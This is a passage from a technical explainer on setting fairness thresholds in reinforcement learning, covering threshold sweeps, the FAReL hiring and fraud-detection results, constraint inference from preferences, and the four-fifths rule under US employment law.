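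The limit applied to decisions while the weights applied to results, so this comparison does not cleanly test constraints against objectives. A better comparison would limit the gap in scores and also require each group's average score to be at least as high as under the profit-only policy. The lender could then not close the gap by lowering any group's average below that level, but a policy that meets all the limits might not exist.

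*Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards* (Blandin and Kash, 2024) shows that a weighted objective can guarantee that no group's qualifications are lowered to achieve equality. The guarantee holds only for suitable weights, which the designer still has to choose.

### Sweeping the threshold

A designer who doesn't know which threshold to choose can train a policy for each of several values and compare them. Balakrishnan and colleagues did this in their subsidy simulation, where they limited the effect of gender on people's benefits. The policies' cost levelled off at around 4, roughly the unconstrained level, so loosening the limit beyond about 3.5 made no difference, and only thresholds from zero to about 3.5 were worth considering.

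People choosing a threshold need to see who gets a subsidy under each policy, as well as the curve of reward against threshold. In the same simulation, the unconstrained policy gave subsidies to almost all men and no women. Some of the fair policies refused everyone, while another gave more subsidies to women than to men, with a similar loss of reward.

In *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025) set no threshold in advance. They treat each fairness measure as an extra reward and train one neural network to produce many policies, none of which is worse than another on every goal. The user tells the network what reward totals to aim for.

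They tested this on two simulations. In one, an employer builds a team of 100 from applicants modelled on the Belgian population and must treat men and women fairly. In the other, a card company decides which transactions need an extra identity check and must treat customers from two continents fairly. The table shows some of the resulting policies. Unfairness is summed over up to 1,000 decisions, and zero is ideal. The rewards shown are correct only if a published value of zero means matching the best reward from ordinary training, which was 46.5 in hiring and 906 in fraud detection.

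| Policy | Reward | Gap between groups | Unfairness between individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, reward only | 46.5 | 1.1 | 135 |
| Hiring, all three goals | 25.7 | 1.3 | 77 |
| Hiring, all three goals | 20.1 | 0.4 | 49 |
| Hiring, all three goals | 6.4 | 3.7 | 32 |
| Fraud, reward only | 824 | 26 | 145 |
| Fraud, all three goals | 699 | 9 | 137 |
| Fraud, all three goals | 579 | 13 | 109 |

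Cimpean and colleagues describe the loss of reward as minor. That is defensible for fraud detection, where cutting the gap between groups from 26 to 9 reduced the reward by 15%. It does not fit hiring, where even the three-goal policy with the highest reward in this comparison had 45% less reward than the reward-only policy.

The measure of individual fairness may explain part of this loss. In the published formula, the similarity between two applicants is a separate term that the policy can't change. A policy can therefore improve its score only by treating applicants more alike, however much their qualifications differ, and it scores best when it hires everyone with the same probability.

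Cimpean and colleagues also find that group and individual fairness need not imply each other. Their evidence includes a second individual measure, *consistency*, which compares the decision about each person with the decisions about the five most similar people, again with zero as the ideal. Hiring policies trained only for equal hiring rates almost eliminated the gap between groups but still scored between 53 and 89 on this measure, compared with 83 to 92 for reward-only policies.

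In hiring, training for consistency reduced the consistency measure to 3 or less and also kept the gap between groups small. In fraud detection, it left gaps between groups of 15 to 56, compared with 6 to 8 for policies trained for parity. The two individual measures also conflicted, since the consistent hiring policies scored 102 or worse on the other individual measure. A designer who sets a threshold for only one measure can't assume that the policy will also do well on the others.

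### Thresholds do not transfer

A threshold that suits one task can be too strict for another. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, tested a single threshold across tasks with simulated robots. In the navigation tasks, the cost is the number of collisions in a run, and the limits are normally 20 for reaching a goal, 35 for pushing an object and 40 for pressing the right button. With a limit of 20 for every task, performance collapsed on the two harder ones. Even for a method given the true costs, the return fell from 4.77 to 1.81 on the pushing task and from 8.96 to 2.62 on the button task.

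A limit on the gap between groups can be too loose or too strict, just as a limit on robot collisions can. A limit of 5 percentage points may have no effect on a lender whose groups have similar records, and may rule out every policy for a lender whose groups start far apart.

The study mainly aimed to infer a limit from people's judgements. An evaluator compares pairs of runs and marks each run as acceptable or not, so nobody has to specify a number. The standard statistical model for such comparisons underestimates rare but very large costs. On the goal task, it produced a policy that met the learned limit but averaged 27 collisions, above the true limit of 20. Li and colleagues corrected the model by pushing unacceptable runs further from the boundary, which reduced the average to 18.5.

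In the robot tests, a program that knew the true costs supplied the judgements. Human evaluators would disagree more, especially about fairness. Each robot task also used 20,000 queries.

### Where the law supplies a number

US employment law offers a ready-made threshold. Under federal guidelines from 1978, agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. When group A has the higher rate, this *four-fifths rule* fits the signed-cost format:

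$$c(s,a) = \rho(s,a)\left[\frac{0.8\cdot\mathbf{1}(z=A)}{p_A} - \frac{\mathbf{1}(z=B)}{p_B}\right]$$

Here ρ is 1 for a hire and 0 for a rejection, and the threshold is zero. If an employer hires 60% of group A and 50% of group B, the expected cost is 0.8 × 0.60 − 0.50 = −0.02, so the employer passes. With rates of 40% and 30%, the cost is 0.8 × 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.02 and the employer fails, although the gap is 10 percentage points in both cases.

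The 80% rule is a rough screening test and does not define lawful hiring. An employer that fails it can argue that its selection method is job-related and necessary for the business, and an employer that passes can still face a claim. Constrained optimisation tends to find policies that only just meet the limit, and a policy that only just reaches 80% is not guaranteed to be lawful.

Federal enforcement has also weakened. In April 2025, an executive order told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against *disparate impact* (unequal effects, even without proof of intent to discriminate). But an executive order can't repeal the Civil Rights Act, and Congress wrote liability for disparate impact in employment into that law in 1991.

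The 1991 amendments also forbid employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-off scores on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Federal rules forbid creditors to consider race or sex when they assess an applicant, with narrow exceptions. The linear program for group parity can produce a different cut-off for each group, so a policy could meet the numerical limit unlawfully unless the designer also requires it to treat people with the same record alike.
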